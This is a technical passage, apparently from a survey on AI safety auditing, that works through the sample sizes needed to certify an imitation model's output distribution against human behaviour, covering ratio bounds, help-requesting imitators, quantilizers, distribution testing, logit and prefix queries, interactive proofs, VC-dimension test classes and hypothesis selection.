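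### Assumptions that make the ratio measurable

Gorla, Jalouzot and colleagues (2022), in *On the (Im)Possibility of Estimating Various Notions of Differential Privacy*, try to estimate the largest ratio directly. They first strengthen the impossibility result by showing that every estimator fails on some pair of distributions, even if the number of samples is unlimited and the stopping point can depend on the samples already drawn. This holds for any required precision and confidence, and even if the ratio counts only outcomes that are possible under both distributions.

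They then assume that the outputs are numbers in a closed interval and that both probability densities change slowly across it. The estimator can then divide the interval into narrow bins, count the samples in each bin and report the largest ratio of counts. On the interval from 0 to 1, with slopes no steeper than 1, their formula requires about 30 million samples from each distribution to estimate the logarithm of the ratio to within 0.1 with 90% confidence. In an experiment with noise from a truncated Laplace distribution, about 1/400 of the samples required by the formula were enough.

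The smoothness assumption alone limits the ratio, before the auditor takes any samples. A density on this interval with slopes no steeper than 1 must stay between 0.5 and 1.5, so no ratio can exceed 3. Gorla and colleagues point out that a company could also manipulate the estimate by lying about how smooth its algorithm is. They offer a partial check that compares the counts in adjacent bins.

The method also works for a finite set of outcomes if the auditor knows a lower limit on each outcome's probability. For an imitator, the auditor would need to know a minimum rate at which people do each thing M does, which is close to what the ratio test was meant to establish. Smoothness is also a poor assumption for sentences, because a small change to a sentence can make it far more or less likely.

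### Building the bound into the imitator

A developer could instead design M so that it meets the bound without a test. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2022), in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*, define an imitator that deliberately underestimates the probability of every action. It starts with a list of possible models of the person it imitates, each with a prior weight, and updates the weights by Bayes' rule whenever it sees that person act. At each step it does the following:

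1. It ranks the models by their current weight.
2. It keeps a model if its weight is at least τ times the total weight of that model and all those ranked above it, where τ is a small number chosen in advance.
3. It gives each action the lowest probability that any of the remaining models gives it.
4. With the probability left over, it asks the person to choose the action.

Suppose two models remain, one matching H in the earlier table of three responses and the other matching M.

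| Response | Model A | Model B | Imitator |
|---|---|---|---|
| comply | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| ask a question | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.20 |
| refuse | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.10 |
| leave the choice to the person | – | – | 0.10 |

If either model is right, the imitator takes each action by itself at most as often as the person would, so c = 1 for its own choices. The person may also refuse when asked, which brings the total probability of refusal to 0.11 if model A is right. In general, if the imitator asks with probability θ, each action is at most 1 + θ times as likely as it would be if the person always chose.

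This design avoids the problem of the missing outcome because the imitator doesn't have to find out whether people do x. If one plausible model gives x the probability β and another gives it zero, the imitator never does x by itself and instead asks for help slightly more often. But it may leave out many things that people rarely do.

A quantilizer can use such an imitator as its base, with "ask the person" as one possible output. If nobody is available to ask, the developer can rescale the remaining probabilities by 1/(1 − θ), which is also the value of c. The developer can calculate c from the models without new human samples, but it grows quickly with the length of the output. If the models leave 5% of the probability unassigned at each token, c is 2.8 for a 20-token reply and about 2 × 10^22 for a thousand tokens.

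The guarantee assumes that one of the models on the list is exactly right. If that model has prior weight w, Cohen and colleagues prove that it stays among the remaining models forever with probability at least 1 − τ/w. With w = 10^-6 and τ = 10^-9, this bound is 99.9%. If the developer fixes the set of models before a quantilizer starts selecting, the chance of failure, at most 0.1%, is not multiplied by 1/q, because the failure depends only on past data.

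They also prove that requests for help become rare. If θ is the probability of asking at each step, the expected sum of θ³ over all time is at most

A·τ^(−3)·(24/w + 12),

where A is the number of actions. The sum is finite, so θ has to shrink towards zero, but the limit can be enormous. With three actions and the values above, it is 7 × 10^34. An imitator that asked for help at every step would take 7 × 10^34 steps to reach it, so the theorem doesn't guarantee any saving of human time before then. Since τ has to be well below w, the limit grows roughly as 1/w⁴. If the prior halves a model's weight for every extra bit in its program, a person who takes 1,000 bits to describe has a w of about 2^-1000, and the limit exceeds 2^4000. Cohen and colleagues call this dependence a weakness. They suggest that a period of watching the person before the imitator starts could raise w considerably, provided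 that the models disagree early on.

In practice the imitator may ask for far less help. In a toy example by Cohen and colleagues, it imitates a travel agent who chooses restaurants for three demanding clients. It considers about half a million models, with τ = 10^-14. In 20 runs of 32,768 steps, it asked for help an average of 487 times per run, about 4% of the steps at which a client needed a recommendation, and no client left. If the models start with equal weights, the theorem's limit for this example is about 2 × 10^50.

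Another theorem bounds the probability of harmful events over many steps, assuming that the world reacts to an action in the same way whether the imitator or the person chose it. If an event would be very unlikely with the person always in charge, it remains unlikely with the imitator, but the upper bound on its probability shrinks only as a power of the logarithm of its probability under the person. With w = 10^-6, τ = 10^-9 and three actions, the bound is useless even for a single step unless the person's own probability of causing the event is below about e^(−4 × 10^11).

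A simpler calculation is more useful over short runs. Since 1 + θ is at most 2, over t steps an event can be at most 2^t times as likely as it is among people, apart from the chance τ/w that the right model drops out. Over five steps, that factor is 32.

The method is also impractical to compute. The list can contain every program that runs in linear time, which makes the imitator computable in principle, but no developer could update the weights of all these programs. A practical version would train a handful of neural networks and request help when their predictions differ. Cohen and colleagues cite experiments in which imitators of this kind were more robust, but all of them used environments that could be restarted after a mistake.

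A small set of networks may not include a model that is exactly right, and Cohen and colleagues concede that assuming it does is often unrealistic. If networks trained on the same data all give 1% probability to a theft that no person would commit, their lowest estimate is also 1%, and the imitator steals 1% of the time without asking anyone.

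## Lowering the cost with structure or richer access

The figure of 10^19 human replies comes from a lower bound for an M that spreads its probability evenly over all 50^20 strings of 20 tokens. Most of those strings are nonsense, so the bound may not apply to the imitator under test.

### The effective number of outcomes

Among reference distributions with at most n outcomes, the uniform one is the hardest to test, as *Testing with Non-identically Distributed Samples* (2023) notes. Valiant and Valiant, in *An Automatic Inequality Prover and Instance Optimal Identity Testing*, replaced the worst case with a separate answer for each M. If the auditor knows M, the number of human samples needed to test equality is, up to constant factors,

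N = (Σ M(x)^(2/3))^(3/2) / ε²,

where the sum leaves out M's rarest outcomes, up to a total probability of order ε. M may even have infinitely many outcomes, so replies can have any length.

The exponents follow from the rate for uniform distributions. Suppose M gives each of m outcomes a probability of about p, and H and M differ by ε within this group. The group's total probability is w = mp, so the distance among samples that fall in the group is ε/w. A uniformity test therefore needs √m·w²/ε² samples from the group. Only a fraction w of all samples fall there, so the auditor needs √m·w/ε² samples in total, which equals (m·p^(2/3))^(3/2)/ε². A general M is a collection of such groups. *A New Approach for Testing Properties of Discrete Distributions* (2016) gives a tester whose sample count matches the formula up to logarithmic factors, with an analysis that takes two paragraphs.

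We can write the formula as √s/ε², where s is the effective number of outcomes. If M is uniform over a set of replies, s is the size of that set.

If each token of M's replies carries 3 bits on average, equivalent to a choice among eight equally likely continuations, a 20-token reply carries 60 bits, and s is about 2^60, or 1.2 × 10^18. At ε = 0.1, the auditor needs about 10^11 human replies, or about 13 from every person alive. The worst case requires about 100 million times as many.

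Even with this reduction, each extra 3-bit token multiplies N by √8, or about 2.8. With 500 such tokens, s is 2^1500 and N is about 6 × 10^227. A million human replies are enough at ε = 0.1 only if s is at most 10^8, which is about 27 bits or nine tokens.

The auditor can take s to be 2 to the power of the average number of bits only if M's replies, apart from a few rare ones, all have roughly the same probability. Suppose M gives one stock phrase half the time and otherwise chooses evenly among 2^118 other replies. The stock phrase carries 1 bit and each of the others carries 119, so the average is still 60. But the formula gives 2^58/ε², or 3 × 10^19 human replies at ε = 0.1, because the auditor has to test the varied half as well. This is 270 million times as many as for evenly spread replies with the same average.

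An auditor who can read M's probabilities can check for this without human data by drawing replies from M and looking at how widely their bit counts vary. The sum in the formula equals the average of M(x)^(−1/3) over draws from M, once the auditor discards the rarest draws.

The formula depends on M but not on H. If M is much narrower than human behaviour, the test needs few samples, because people soon produce something that M almost never produces and the auditor rejects M. If the auditor can only sample M, the number of samples needed depends on features of both unknown distributions, as *A New Approach for Testing Properties of Discrete Distributions* explains.

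The reduction in samples is also smaller when the auditor wants to accept an imperfect imitator. Canonne and colleagues' tolerance formula for a particular M combines the sum above with (Σ √M(x))², which reflects how hard M is to learn, and the number of outcomes left after discarding the rarest. When M is uniform over 2^60 replies, the last two quantities both equal 2^60. With ε₁ = 0.05 and ε₂ = 0.1, the auditor then needs about 3 × 10^19 human replies, ignoring logarithmic factors. Concentration therefore brings the number far below the worst case of 3 × 10^33 for 20 tokens, but it is still more than anyone could collect.

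A quantilizer gains less, because at the ε of 10^-5 that a 0.01-quantilizer needed, an equality test with s = 2^60 again takes 10^19 replies. A ratio bound gains nothing, because it has to cover the rare outcomes that the formula leaves out.

### Assuming a structure for human behaviour

The auditor could instead rule out the hard cases by assuming that H has some structure, for example that it is a Bayesian network, in which each variable depends directly on only a few others. For text, this could mean that each token depends only on the d tokens before it. Each position then has at most K^d contexts with K probabilities each, so at most L·K^(d+1) probabilities describe H completely. Learning them takes on the order of L·K^(d+1)/ε² replies, apart from logarithmic factors.

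For 20 tokens with 50 options each, d = 1 and ε = 0.1, this is 5 million replies, which a large company could collect. With d = 4, it is 6 × 10^11 replies.

People's behaviour rarely fits a small d. In the passcode 123123, the last three digits repeat the first three, and a network with d = 1 can't represent that habit. A programmer uses a variable name hundreds of tokens after choosing it. A small d is more plausible for short sequences of simple choices, where each choice depends mostly on the previous one.

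Checking the assumption from samples is as hard as the original problem. The uniform distribution satisfies it for every d. If a uniform H is changed as in Paninski's construction, with the two replies in each pair differing only in their last token, then the last token depends on the whole reply before it, and H is no longer close to any network with a small d. But with far fewer than √n samples, the auditor can't tell the altered H from the uniform one. Du, Tankala and colleagues (2026) use the same connection in *Differentially Private Verification of Distribution Properties* to reduce uniformity testing to testing whether yes-or-no attributes are independent.

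An auditor can check a strong assumption with relatively few replies only by relying on a weaker one. For example, if H certainly has d at most 2, a few hundred million replies are enough to learn H and check whether d = 1 would suffice, but those replies provide no evidence for the limit of 2.

Another approach describes H with a weighted automaton, a machine with finitely many states that multiplies weights as it reads a string and adds up the results over all possible routes through its states. *Identity Testing for Stochastic Languages* (Agarwal, Singh and Thakkar, 2025) studies the stochastic languages, or probability distributions over strings of any length, that such automata can compute. Long strings are exponentially rare in these distributions, so the auditor can discard all strings above some length and apply a standard test to the rest. This takes on the order of √n/ε² + n/log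 n samples, where n is the number of strings that remain.

The cut-off makes n finite but still enormous. Suppose a reply continues after each token with probability 0.9, so the average reply is ten tokens long. To leave out at most 1% of the probability, the auditor must keep all strings of up to 44 tokens. With 50 options per token, n is about 6 × 10^74, and n/log n is about 3 × 10^72.

Agarwal and colleagues prove that weighted automata can approximate any distribution over strings as closely as one likes. Human behaviour therefore meets this assumption almost automatically, but the assumption also excludes almost none of the hard cases. It could save samples only if the number of states were limited, and the auditor would have to justify that limit for people. It can also be hard to check that a machine's probabilities add up to 1. No algorithm can always decide this for a more general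 kind of machine, but with non-negative weights and linear updates the question reduces to a system of linear equations, and Agarwal and colleagues give a polynomial-time check.

In *From Transformers to Weighted Automata*, Agarwal, Faizi and colleagues (2026) try to connect weighted automata to language models by rewriting the attention step of a one-layer transformer as a recurrent calculation and approximating it with an automaton. They also propose a way to test from samples alone whether a model's output distribution is close to that of some automaton. Because automata can approximate everything, a positive result means little unless the automaton is small.

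The approximation needs a table with one row for every possible beginning and one column for every possible ending. With 50 options for each token and beginnings of up to ten tokens, the table has about 10^17 rows. The work could help an auditor understand a very small M, but it provides no evidence that people behave like a small automaton.

### Prefix queries and logits

Richer access to the distributions helps much more than these assumptions about their form. Because a language model will continue any text it receives, an auditor can make a prefix query, which means choosing a beginning and getting one next token. With logit access, the auditor sees the probabilities of all possible next tokens at once. In *Total Variation Distance Estimation in Autoregressive Models*, Price, Tian and colleagues (2026) work out how many such queries are needed to estimate the TV between two models to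 within ε.

With logits for both models, the method is short. Call the models M and M′.

1. Draw an output x from M.
2. Multiply the next-token probabilities along x to get M(x) and M′(x).
3. Record 1 − M′(x)/M(x), or zero if that is negative.
4. Repeat, and average the results.

The expected value of the average is exactly the TV. Each result lies between 0 and 1, so Hoeffding's inequality gives the number of outputs needed, which doesn't depend on n. For ε = 0.05 and 90% confidence, 600 outputs are needed. Drawing each output and computing its two probabilities takes about 3L queries, so the total is of order L/ε².

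Price and colleagues prove that no method with logit access can do better by more than a constant factor. In their hard case, each of many possible openings leads down a hidden path of roughly L tokens, and the auditor can tell whether the two models agree only at the end of the path. Finding the end takes about L queries, and the auditor has to inspect about 1/ε² paths to estimate how often the models disagree.

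If the auditor gets only single tokens, it has to estimate each probability along x by repeating the same prefix query. The errors accumulate over the L positions, so with r repetitions at each position, the average squared error in the result for one output is of order LK/r. Reducing this error to ε² for every output would take about L²K/ε⁴ queries in total.

Price and colleagues reduce the total with multilevel Monte Carlo. They get a rough answer by using few repetitions for most outputs. Then, on fewer outputs, they measure how much the answer changes each time r doubles, and add these changes to the rough answer. The changes get smaller at each level, so the levels with the most repetitions need only a few outputs. The total falls to L²K/ε², apart from logarithmic factors.

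The rates below are for outputs of 1,000 tokens with K = 20 and ε = 0.05. They omit constants and the log²(1/ε) factor in the upper bound for prefix samples.

| Access to both models | Queries that are enough | Queries that are necessary |
|---|---|---|
| prefix samples | L²K/ε² = 8 × 10^9 | LK/(ε² log K) = 3 × 10^6 |
| logits | L/ε² = 4 × 10^5 | L/ε² = 4 × 10^5 |

The lower bound for prefix samples comes from models that emit a filler token most of the time and an informative one about once in L tokens. It is not known whether the remaining factor of L is necessary. An earlier method by Meel, Kumar and Pote used L³m/ε⁵ queries, where m is the size of the whole vocabulary. With the 151,643 tokens of the Qwen models, that would be 5 × 10^20 queries. Plain samples would be infeasible here, since even an equality test over 20^1000 outputs takes about 10^653 samples in the worst case.

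Price and colleagues also used their estimator to compare two real inference engines, vllm and sglang, which are programs that run a trained model and serve its outputs. Both ran the same weights of a small model, Qwen3-0.6B, restricted to the 20 most likely tokens at each step. For one prompt and outputs of 500 tokens, the estimated TV between the engines was 0.586.

About half of this came from outputs containing a token that one engine allowed and the other excluded. Such outputs would make an estimate of KL divergence infinite. The result also depended on how the engines batched requests. Rescoring the same outputs lowered the estimate to 0.363 in batches of 256 and 0.423 in batches of 1,024.

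Such differences come from tiny numerical errors that add up over hundreds of tokens. They matter for certification because M is the distribution that users receive, which the weights alone don't determine. If two engines are 0.586 apart, then by the triangle inequality at least one must have a TV of 0.293 or more from H, the human behaviour, on that prompt. A certificate therefore has to name the engine and its settings as well as the weights.

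The probabilities that an engine reports also vary slightly between identical requests. This makes two copies of the same system look different until the auditor averages repeated measurements. If the relative error is σ, an auditor using Price and colleagues' method needs about (L + L²σ²)/ε² queries, again ignoring logarithmic factors. The largest σ they report for the two engines, 0.019, would raise the number of queries for 1,000 tokens only from 4 × 10^5 to 5 × 10^5.

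Once an auditor has certified M, they can use these methods to estimate the distance between M and any new version the developer releases, without collecting more human data. The new version's distance from H is at most this distance plus M's distance from H.

### Asking people to continue a text

In the comparison that matters, between M and H, the auditor can read logits only from M, because people have none. Price and colleagues point out that their analysis allows different access to the two distributions, so exact access to M removes the repeated queries on M's side. But about 8 × 10^9 queries on the human side remain in the example.

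The prefix method also requires repeating the same query many times. Even its roughest level needs on the order of LK = 20,000 independent continuations of the same text. A person remembers earlier continuations and can't be reset, so later ones wouldn't be independent. An imitator that asks its demonstrator for help during learning avoids this problem because it needs only one answer at each moment that comes up.

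The auditor could show one transcript to 20,000 different people and ask each for the next word. This measures something well defined, but usually not H. Suppose half of a population writes formally and opens with "Dear", while the other half writes casually and opens with "Hey". Asked to continue someone else's opening, formal writers would produce "Dear Sir" or "Hey there", and casual writers would produce "Dear friend" or "Hey mate".

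| Greeting | One person writes it all | A new person writes each word |
|---|---|---|
| Dear Sir | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| Dear friend | 0 | 0.25 |
| Hey mate | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| Hey there | 0 | 0.25 |

The TV between the two columns is 0.5, so an M that imitates individual writers perfectly would fail badly against the second column. The columns differ because an opening carries information about who wrote it. Under H, only people who chose to write "Dear" continue it, whereas the auditor asks everyone to continue it.

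To measure H, the auditor would have to ask only people who would have written the same beginning themselves. Half the population might qualify if the beginning is one word, but only about one person in 2^60 would qualify if it is 20 tokens at 3 bits each.

The second column is the right target for some uses. If staff on successive shifts continue the same case file, or M takes over a conversation that a person began, the developer wants to know what a typical person would do from that point on. The auditor can collect independent samples of human continuations by showing people partial records and asking them to complete the rest. A certificate based on these samples should describe H as the way people continue partial records. It doesn't cover complete outputs that one person would write alone.

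### Choosing from a restricted set

Theorists also study conditional queries, a more general kind of access in which the auditor names any set S of outcomes and receives a sample from the distribution restricted to S. A prefix query also restricts the distribution, to strings with a given beginning, but it reveals only the next token.

Conditional queries almost remove the dependence on n. If the auditor knows M and may choose each set after seeing earlier answers, an identity test takes about 1/ε² queries, whatever the size of the outcome space. If the auditor must choose all the sets in advance and has no description of either distribution, Kamath (2026) proves in *Tight Bounds for Equivalence Testing with Non-Adaptive Conditional Samples* that about (log n)/ε² queries are necessary and sufficient, apart from smaller logarithmic factors. The best earlier test for this case used about log^12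 n queries.

Kamath's algorithm picks a number r at random, puts each outcome into S with probability 1/r, and compares the two distributions within S. For the comparison to work, S must contain more than one of the outcomes that H and M produce, but not so many that no single one stands out. The best r depends on how many outcomes H and M produce, which the auditor doesn't know. The algorithm therefore has to cover every scale from 2 up to n, which accounts for the factor log n.

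The next table compares the kinds of access for 20-token replies with K = 50 and ε = 0.1, when the auditor has the same access to both distributions. It leaves out constants and smaller logarithmic factors.

| Access to both distributions | Task | Queries |
|---|---|---|
| plain samples | testing equality | 10^24 |
| prefix samples | estimating TV | 2 × 10^6 |
| conditional queries with sets chosen in advance | testing equality | 8,000 |
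| logits | estimating TV | 2,000 |

Eight thousand questions would be a manageable number, but people couldn't answer them, because each would ask a person to reply using only the entries on a random list that might contain 10^30 strings. The auditor could imitate such a query by collecting ordinary replies and keeping those on the list. If the list holds a thousandth of H's probability, this takes about a thousand replies for each answer. If the list contains only a few of the s replies that people effectively choose between, it takes on the order of s.

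An auditor can make a conditional query about two outcomes by asking people, "Which of these replies would you give?" If their answers followed H, the auditor would learn how much more common one reply is than the other, even when both are extremely rare. A test of a ratio bound needs this information, which would take many plain samples to get. But people who see two finished replies may pick the one they think is better, even if they would have written neither. The auditor would then be certifying M against their judgement instead of their behaviour.

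### Using a prediction of human behaviour

An auditor usually has some idea of what H looks like, perhaps from last year's data or from another model. In *Optimal Algorithms for Augmented Testing of Discrete Distributions*, Aliakbarpour, Indyk and colleagues (2024) add such a prediction to the usual tests. The tester receives the predicted distribution and a suggested limit α on its TV distance from H. It can accept, reject, or report that the prediction is farther than α from H. Its answers must be reliable even if the prediction is bad.

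When M is known, the auditor can compute d, the TV distance between M and the prediction. If d is at most α, the prediction doesn't help, and the test still needs order √n/ε² samples. If d exceeds α, about 1/(d − α)² samples are enough. With d = 0.2 and α = 0.05, that is about 44 samples, however large n is.

This large saving never helps a good imitator. If the prediction is within α of H and M is further than α from the prediction, then M can't equal H, so the auditor needs only a few samples to reject M or to find that the prediction was wrong. To accept M, the auditor needs a prediction close to M, and the theorem gives no saving in that case, even if the prediction is M itself and d is zero.

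When the auditor can only sample M, a prediction also helps with acceptance, but only slightly. The number of samples becomes n^(2/3)·α^(1/3)/ε^(4/3), or √n/ε² if that is larger. For 20-token replies at ε = 0.1, a prediction within α = 0.01 of H reduces the requirement from 10^24 to about 2 × 10^23. To reach the minimum of 10^19, the prediction's error would have to be about 10^-15.

In experiments, Aliakbarpour and colleagues needed less than a twentieth as many samples as a standard test on artificial distributions built to be hard, and up to 40% fewer on network traffic data. The prediction helped in practice even when its TV from the truth was large, provided it identified the most common outcomes correctly. The researchers warn that the α at which their procedure stops is not an estimate of the prediction's error, so an auditor can't use it as a tolerant test that needs few samples.

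### Checking a developer's proof

A developer may hold far more human data than the auditor. In an interactive proof, a prover who knows a lot about a distribution tries to convince a verifier who has only a few samples and doesn't trust the prover. Here the developer would be the prover and the auditor the verifier. An honest developer should be able to convince the auditor of a true claim, but nothing a dishonest developer sends should convince the auditor of a false one.

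A prover doesn't reduce the number of samples needed to test equality. Herman and Rothblum (2025), in *Proving Natural Distribution Properties is Harder than Testing Them*, cite a proof by Chiesa and Gur that a verifier still needs order √n samples to check that a distribution is uniform, as many as the auditor would need alone. *Verification of Statistical Properties* (2026) gives the same lower bound for the verifier in closeness testing. It also defines proofs with several provers who can't communicate and who each know only one of the distributions. A developer could then be the prover for M and a polling company the prover for H.

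Provers do help with tolerance. To show that H is within a certain TV distance of uniform, a verifier with a prover needs only about √n samples, compared with n/log n for an auditor alone. Herman and Rothblum show that the honest prover must draw at least order n samples unless the verifier draws nearly n, in which case there is little point in having a prover.

Their argument assumes that the prover sends the verifier all its samples. If the prover has far fewer than n samples, most outcomes are missing from the list. The verifier could then make up an equally convincing list by choosing outcomes at random, without any data about the distribution, so the prover's list can't reduce the number of samples the verifier needs.

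This division of work is realistic for passcodes. A company with several million customers could act as the prover, and an outside auditor could check its claim with far fewer codes. For 20-token replies, an honest developer would need on the order of 10^34 human samples to prepare the proof, and the auditor would still need about 10^17.

Proving that M differs from H is much easier. Suppose a critic claims that the TV between them is at least 0.1. The auditor secretly tosses a coin to choose H or M, draws one output from it, and asks the critic which source it came from. If M equals H, the critic is right half the time. If the claim is true and the critic knows both distributions well, the critic is right at least 55% of the time. A few hundred rounds are enough to distinguish these success rates, regardless of n. Du and colleagues report that in some settings the verifier can need only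 a constant number of samples when the claim being proved is distance from uniformity instead of uniformity.

This critic must know H well enough to say which source is more likely to have produced any given output. Du and colleagues also describe 2025 work on proofs that two distributions are far apart, in which the honest prover needs more samples if the verifier takes fewer. A critic who can name a single event whose probability differs by 0.1 between H and M doesn't need a protocol, because the auditor can estimate that event's probability under H from a few hundred human samples.

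## Replacing full closeness by a fixed set of tests

Certifying closeness in TV takes so many samples because TV covers every event, including sets of replies that nobody could describe. An auditor can make a weaker claim about a fixed set of yes-or-no questions, called a test class, such as "Does the reply refuse?" and "Does the plan move a customer's money?". The certificate then states that, for every question in the class, the share of outputs with the answer "yes" differs by at most ε between H and M.

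Each question corresponds to an event, the set of outputs for which the answer is yes. If the class contains every possible question, the largest difference equals TV. With a smaller class, the largest difference is at most TV, so a large difference on one question proves that TV is large, but agreement on every question in the class doesn't prove that TV is small.

By Hoeffding's inequality, about 18,000 human samples are enough to estimate the answer to one question to within 0.01 with 95% confidence. For 1,000 questions at once, 53,000 are enough, because the number needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of questions. The auditor can estimate M's answers as precisely as necessary by drawing more outputs from M.

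The auditor must choose the questions before looking at the human samples. Otherwise, one of them could be "Is this reply one of those we collected?" The answer is yes for every collected reply and almost always no for M's replies, even if M equals H.

### VC dimension

Some useful classes contain infinitely many questions, such as "Is the reply longer than t tokens?" for every t. For these, the auditor needs to know how many ways the class can split a set of outputs into yes and no.

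The VC dimension, d, of a class of questions is the size of the largest set of outputs that the class can split in every possible way. Given replies of 10 and 20 tokens, a length threshold can give yes for both, for neither, or for only the longer one, but never for only the shorter one. So d is 1, as *Fair Prophets* (2026) notes for the equivalent class of upper intervals. For "Is the length between s and t?", d is 2, because no interval contains 10 and 30 but leaves out 20. A scoring rule that adds up 99 features with adjustable weights and compares the total with an adjustable threshold can have a d of 100. The class of all questions has a d of n.

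A class with VC dimension d can split N samples in at most (eN/d)^d ways, a result known as Sauer's lemma. For a million samples and d = 100 this is about 10^443, compared with 10^301,030 for the class of all questions. The logarithm of the smaller number takes the place of the logarithm of the number of questions. Aiyer and colleagues use this argument to show that, with failure probability δ, the number of human samples needed to estimate the largest difference to within ε is of order

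(d·log(1/ε) + log(1/δ))/ε².

The formula doesn't depend on n, the size of the outcome space. For d = 100, ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.01, it gives about 5 × 10^6 samples, leaving out constants, whether M produces passcodes or plans of any length. Tolerance requires few extra samples, because the auditor estimates each difference instead of testing for equality. In *Graph-based Discriminators*, Livni and Mansour (2019) give the rate as d/ε², without the logarithm, and state that it is both necessary and sufficient.

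At the ε of 10^-5 that a quantilizer may need, the formula gives about 10^13 samples.

The formula also shows how weak the certificate is. Five million random human replies represent people to within about 0.01 on every question in a class with d = 100. A model that replays random entries from a stored list of such replies would therefore pass at a slightly larger ε, even though its TV distance from H is close to 1 if people's replies are varied.

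### Fewer samples for rare events

The figure of 10^13 allows for events of any frequency, including those that half of all people cause. A quantilizer's auditor cares mostly about harms that people rarely cause, and the measured frequency of a rare event varies much less by chance. If an event has probability p, its share of N samples typically varies by √(p/N).

Har-Peled and Sharir (2009), in *Relative (p, ε)-Approximations in Geometry*, apply this to a whole class at once. Their result, which *ABRA* (2016) restates in plain notation, requires a number of samples of order

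(d·log(1/p) + log(1/δ))/(η²p).

With that many samples, the auditor can estimate the probability of every event in the class to within a fraction η of its true value if that probability is at least p, and to within ηp if it is smaller. With d = 100, p = 10^-5 and η = 1/2, about 5 × 10^8 human samples are enough, 25,000 times fewer than before. *Learning the dependence structure of rare events* (2015) explains the saving by treating Np, the expected number of times an event of probability p is observed, as the effective sample size, which is about 5,000 here.

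The saving is smaller for more common events. If people cause the events once in a thousand cases, measuring their frequencies to within 10^-5 takes about 7 × 10^9 samples.

We can also use this result to get a ratio bound for the events in the class. Set p to 5 × 10^-6 and accept M if, for every event E in the class, M(E) is at most p plus twice E's share among the human samples. With about 10^9 samples, a perfect imitator passes with probability 99%, and any M that passes almost certainly satisfies

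M(E) ≤ 3·H(E) + 10^-5.

A 0.01-quantilizer built on M then causes E with probability at most 300·H(E) + 0.001. About four million samples are enough for a single named harm. Covering every event over 20-token replies with a similar exception took about 10^22 samples, even in the favourable case of a uniform M.

Some questions have numerical answers, such as how many dollars of damage a plan does. Aiyer and colleagues show that if no answer can exceed B, on the order of B²·log(1/δ)/ε² samples are enough to estimate the average. Without such a cap, one extremely rare and costly outcome can determine the average, so no fixed number of samples is enough.

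### Choosing the better of two imitators

Aiyer and colleagues prove that for yes-or-no questions there are only two cases. If d is finite, the auditor can estimate the distance between H and M with a precision limited only by the number of samples. If d is infinite, meaning the class can split arbitrarily large sets in every way, no fixed number of samples is enough to estimate the distance for every H. The auditor can still choose between two given models so that the chosen model's distance from H is at most three times the other's, plus ε, and no method can guarantee a factor below three.

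Yannis Yatracos introduced the method for TV in 1985. *Statistically Optimal and Near Linear Time Hypothesis Selection* (Kale, Shaeiri and Talwar, 2026) briefly describes it. M₁ and M₂ denote the two models.

1. Let A be the set of outputs to which M₁ gives more probability than M₂ does.
2. Compute or estimate M₁(A) and M₂(A).
3. Find the share of human samples that fall in A.
4. Choose the model whose probability for A is closer to that share.

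For each human reply, the auditor checks only whether it is more likely under M₁ than under M₂. About 3,000 human samples are enough for ε = 0.05 and 95% confidence, however large n is.

To see where the factor comes from, suppose the auditor chooses M₁, and ignore sampling error. The TV between the two models is M₁(A) − M₂(A), because A is the event on which they differ most. Since the auditor chose M₁, H(A) is at least as close to M₁(A) as to M₂(A), so the TV between the models is at most twice the difference between H(A) and M₂(A). That difference is at most the TV between M₂ and H. By the triangle inequality, the TV between M₁ and H is therefore at most three times the TV between M₂ and H.

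The auditor learns which imitator to prefer without learning whether either is good. Suppose half of all 20-token replies are polite and half are blunt. M₁ is polite 60% of the time and M₂ 40% of the time, and both spread their probability evenly within each group. If 58% of the human sample is polite, the auditor chooses M₁. Now consider two possible populations:

- if people also spread their replies evenly within each group, TV is 0.02 for M₁ and 0.18 for M₂;
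- if people use only a scattered half of the polite replies and a scattered half of the blunt ones, TV is 0.5 for both models.

The auditor can't tell these populations apart until replies start to repeat, which takes about 10^17 samples. Choosing M₁ is right for the first population and harmless for the second.

The choice can also be wrong, as in this example with four kinds of reply:

| Kind of reply | H | M₁ | M₂ |
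|---|---|---|---|
| a | 0.25 | 0.45 | 0.25 |
| b | 0.36 | 0.26 | 0.25 |
| c | 0.25 | 0.05 | 0.25 |
| d | 0.14 | 0.24 | 0.25 |

Here A contains the kinds a and b. Its probability is 0.61 under H, 0.71 under M₁ and 0.50 under M₂, so the auditor chooses M₁. But the TV from H is 0.30 for M₁ and 0.11 for M₂. An auditor could avoid this mistake by counting each kind separately. *The Optimal Approximation Factor in Density Estimation* (Bousquet, Kane and Moran, 2019) proves that no method can always avoid such mistakes, because the differences may lie among outcomes too rare to repeat in the sample. Aamand, Aliakbarpour and colleagues found and corrected a subtle error in that proof in *How fast can you find a good hypothesis?* (2025).

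The method extends to many candidates, because m models have fewer than m² such sets A. To choose among 1,000 saved versions of a model at ε = 0.05, a developer needs about 13,000 human samples. Building a new distribution from the candidates can reduce the factor to 2. Kale and colleagues give an algorithm for this whose running time doesn't depend on n. If the new distribution must be a mixture of the m candidates, Aamand and colleagues show that the best possible factor is 3 − 2/m.

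Aamand and colleagues also consider a developer whose selection method has a moderate chance of failure, so the developer runs it several times and wants the best of the answers. Picking the best answer is another selection problem with its own factor of 3, so the combined guarantee is only a factor of 9. Measuring how good each answer is would avoid this, but it would take nearly n samples.

### Grouping outputs into categories

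Another test class sorts all outputs into k categories and has one test for each combination of categories, which checks whether an output falls in any of them. Its VC dimension is k, and its distance is the TV between the two grouped distributions. The auditor can find the categories' probabilities under M by sampling, so testing equality takes order √k/ε² human samples. With 10,000 categories and ε = 0.1, that is 10,000 replies. A tolerant certificate requires estimating the grouped distance. The simple method in Regol and Coates (2024), *Categorical Generative Model Evaluation via Synthetic Distribution Coarsening*, does this with order k/ε² human samples, or a million replies in the same example.

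Grouping never increases TV, but it can reduce it to zero. Suppose people choose six-digit passcodes uniformly and M chooses uniformly among only the even ones. If the auditor groups codes by their first digit, every category has probability 0.1 under both distributions, so the grouped TV is zero. The true TV is 0.5, and grouping by the last digit would preserve it.

Regol and Coates warn that rankings can also reverse. A second imitator that starts 15% of its codes with 0 and is otherwise uniform has a true TV of 0.05, but grouping by first digit ranks it below the imitator that never produces an odd code.

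Regol and Coates work with artificial data whose true distribution they know. They average over many random groupings to make such reversals less likely, but can't rule them out. Random grouping also shrinks the measured distance. If the auditor sorts the million passcodes at random into 1,000 categories, each category contains roughly equal numbers of odd and even codes, and the grouped distance for the even-only imitator is only about 0.013.

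### Kernel tests

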